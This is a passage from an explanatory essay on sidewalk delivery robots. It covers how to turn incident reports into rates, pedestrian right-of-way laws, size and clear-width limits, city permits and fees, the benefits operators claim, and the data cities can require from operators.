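A petition to pause Chicago's robots had collected more than 350 incident reports by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). To turn reports into a rate, we would have to divide them by some measure of exposure:

rate = number of incidents / number of opportunities for an incident

The 350 incidents would amount to about one in 290 encounters if the robots had met 100,000 people by then, or one in 29,000 if they had met 10 million. We can't tell from the petition which is closer. Its website attracts people who already dislike the robots, and several people may report the same event, while others trip or wait and never report it.

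Online videos have the same problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* (2026) mentions many videos of robots struggling in crowds, stopping suddenly or running red lights. These videos are useful for learning how robots fail, but few people post videos of a robot passing without trouble or causing a two-second delay. The videos therefore probably exaggerate the share of dramatic failures and leave out most small delays.

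Operators do have exposure figures. After the bus shelter crash, Coco told Government Technology that it was the company's first such collision with a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. This is closer to a rate, but one event is too few to estimate it precisely. If the company counted every such collision, the figure is statistically consistent with rates from one per 180,000 miles to one per 40 million. It also doesn't cover people who tripped or had to step into the road.

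A short period without collisions is even weaker evidence. The San José students saw no collisions in 12 hours, but a robot that hit someone every four hours on average would have about a 5% chance of going that long without a collision.

Chicago already collects some of the data it needs. Its permit requires companies to report injuries, according to CBS News, and in December 2025 the city added a robot category to 311, its line for non-emergency requests. To calculate rates from these reports, the city would also need each company's robot-hours and miles by street, and an estimate of how many people the robots met. It could then send observers to a random sample of those streets. If the observers saw 40 blockages and residents had reported two of them, the city could estimate that residents report about one blockage in 20.

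### Who goes first in law

American states commonly call these robots personal delivery devices. Pennsylvania gives them the same rights as pedestrians, but they must yield to all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas, according to the state transportation department's guide *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. The Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 437 (HB 606)* (2026) treats their operation like that of a pedestrian or cyclist, with some exceptions.

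A duty to yield works like a hard limit in a robot's objective. If the encounter with the stroller had happened in Pennsylvania, which imposes this duty, the robot should have waited. But a robot that stops and blocks a narrow sidewalk has arguably yielded too. The duty is also hard to enforce when only the operator has a record of the encounter.

An arrest in Philadelphia shows how the rule can get complicated. On October 14, 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of an Uber Eats robot, as she had done for months to protest robots replacing human delivery workers. PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports that police asked her to step aside so it could finish its delivery, and arrested her for disorderly conduct when she repeatedly refused. She maintains that the protest was lawful.

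The arrest is poor evidence that ordinary pedestrians will have to give way to robots, as they did to cars a century ago. Police did ask a pedestrian to make way for a machine that must yield to pedestrians, but a rule about who goes first doesn't necessarily entitle somebody to block the way on purpose for a long time. Marvin was also protesting about jobs rather than right of way.

### Size, speed and clear width

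Pennsylvania allows robots to weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. A robot at both limits has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, 64 times as much as the 50-kilogram robot in the earlier comparison with cars. The Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia are much lighter, at about 150 pounds, but weight limits can rise. BillTrack50's *B26-0245* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the limit in Washington, D.C., to 275 pounds without cargo. An operator that switches to a heavier robot should increase the collision penalty in its objective, because a collision at the same speed would do more harm.

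The widest robot that Pennsylvania permits is 32 inches across. Federal accessibility standards generally require at least 36 inches of clear width along a walking route, and the U.S. Access Board's 2023 guidelines for sidewalks set 48 inches. If the robot stops at the very edge of the sidewalk, it leaves this much room:

| Sidewalk width | Room left | At least 36 inches? | At least 48 inches? |
|---|---|---|---|
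| 5 feet | 28 inches | No | No |
| 6 feet | 40 inches | Yes | No |
| 7 feet | 52 inches | Yes | Yes |

These rules mainly govern how cities and owners build routes, but a designer could also use them as a hard limit on where a robot may wait. Lampposts, trees and café tables also narrow the sidewalk, so the software would need to measure the clear width rather than the distance from wall to curb.

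The International Organization for Standardization published an overview of "public-area mobile robots" in 2024 as the first part of a series, ISO 4448. The overview is a technical report, so it offers guidance but doesn't set requirements that a city could test a robot against.

### Permits, fees and bans

Cities have very different powers over robots. In Pennsylvania, only the state can authorize an operator, but Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Statutes § 8517* lets a city ban robots from a pedestrian area if it consults the operator and finds that they would be a hazard. Evidence that robots delay pedestrians may not be enough to show a hazard. A city would have a stronger case if it showed that robots push people into the road or block curb ramps.

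State representative Ben Waxman has asked Philadelphia's council to use this power on the city center's most crowded streets. Councilmember Jeffery Young instead proposed a $1,000 surcharge on every robot delivery, which the Inquirer notes would effectively force the robots out of service.

A fee could also put a price on pedestrians' time. If their time is worth $20 an hour, an invented figure, the fee per trip in the sample test would be 13 cents for robot A, which caused 24 seconds of delay, and 5 cents for robot B, which caused 9. An operator paying this fee would have a small reason to choose B. At that rate, Young's surcharge equals 50 hours of delay per delivery, so it makes sense only as a ban.

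Chicago's robots operate under a pilot program, and Popular Science reports that one alderman, Daniel La Spata, temporarily banned both companies from his ward. The program ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts. An expiry date helps the city get data, because the companies need its approval to continue. In Pennsylvania, operators must renew their authorization every year, but with the state, not the city.

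Britain's position was still unsettled in October 2026. Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for pedestrians, called for a complete ban and said no laws governed the robots already running in seven towns and cities. It cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said delivery robots shouldn't be on pavements, though Business Matters notes that the charity didn't give the sample size or dates. The government said existing schemes operate in partnership with local authorities. It plans to allow new trials under the Regulating for Growth Bill, and says a key part of them will be studying the impact on pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable. That impact will be hard to measure if the trials don't include periods without robots.

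### What the public gets in return

Robots could help people who can't easily go out. Some of the people surveyed in San José mentioned deliveries of food and medicine to elderly and disabled people, and more than 70% said they would consider using the service. In December 2026, Serve extended its service to three neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*.

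But these figures measure interest and coverage, not how many people with limited mobility received something they would otherwise have gone without. Pittsburgh's pilot included a pharmacy and still drew only nine orders. Much of Garfield, one of the pilot's three neighborhoods, was too difficult for the robots because its sidewalks were cracked, missing or obstructed. The people who find it hardest to get around may therefore live where the robots can't go. A robot that stops at the curb is also little help to people who can't get down their front steps.

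Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, says every robot trip means "one less trip a car has to make". Whether that is true depends on what the robots replace, and the 1,400 simulated deliveries in Pittsburgh replaced no car trips.

A weaker version of the claim could still justify the robots. If 40 of every 100 robot deliveries would otherwise have come by car, robot B's 100 trips would delay pedestrians by 900 seconds in total, or 22.5 seconds for each car trip avoided. Many people would accept that. With robot A, the delay would be 60 seconds for each car trip avoided. The 40% is invented, but delivery platforms should be able to estimate the real figure from how similar orders were delivered before the robots arrived.

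The third claim is that robots could pay for better sidewalks. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring ways to use the robots' data and revenue for this. Pittsburgh's experience supports using the data, since mapping the routes revealed where sidewalks were broken or missing. However, a fleet that then avoids those streets will stop collecting data on them. Collecting data also conflicts with privacy, and people in San José worried about the cameras even though the city didn't let the robots record anything during its pilot.

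A fee of 13 cents a trip would raise about $95,000 a year from 100 robots that each made 20 trips a day. That might repair some dangerous spots, but it is unlikely to rebuild many streets. A higher fee would raise more if the operators stayed, but a city that came to depend on the money might be reluctant to limit the robots.

### What a city or buyer should request

A city can make data a condition of its permit where state law allows, and a hospital or university can write the same requirements into its contract. The request should cover:

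- The objective's terms and weights, in the detail that the earlier test procedure calls for, plus any hard limits, overriding programs and rules for remote operators.
- Added delay per trip, measured on the street. The city can create a baseline by keeping robots off a few blocks on randomly chosen days and timing people with and without them.
- Blockages by sidewalk width, with the robot-hours for each width. A blockage could mean any time a robot, moving or parked, leaves less than 48 inches of clear width while someone is trying to pass.
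- Evidence for the claimed benefits, such as the number of deliveries to people with limited mobility and the share of trips that replaced a car.
- Complaints by disabled people, counted separately, with what happened and how the operator responded.

The delay study should focus on people who meet a robot. Suppose walking times on a block have a standard deviation of 8 seconds, and a robot delays each person it meets by 2 seconds. A study would need about 250 people who met a robot and 250 from robot-free days to have an 80% chance of detecting the delay. If it timed everyone, and only one person in 20 met a robot, the average delay would be only 0.1 seconds and each group would need about 100,000 people.

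Robot-hours matter for blockages because robots spend most of their time on wide sidewalks. In this invented example, the narrowest sidewalks have the fewest blockages but by far the highest rate:

| Clear width | Blockages | Robot-hours | Blockages per 100 robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 feet | 12 | 100 | 12 |
| 5 to 8 feet | 30 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Over 8 feet | 40 | 8,000 | 0.5 |

An operator that reported only the overall rate, 0.9 per 100 robot-hours, would hide which streets are most likely to leave a wheelchair user stuck.

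Disabled people should be able to complain about a robot by phone, by text or in person, and naming their mobility aid should be optional. A blind person also needs some way to identify the robot, such as a raised number in a standard place. A low count of complaints may mean that the robots cause few problems or that people have started avoiding the street, so the city should also ask local disabled residents directly, including those who no longer go there.
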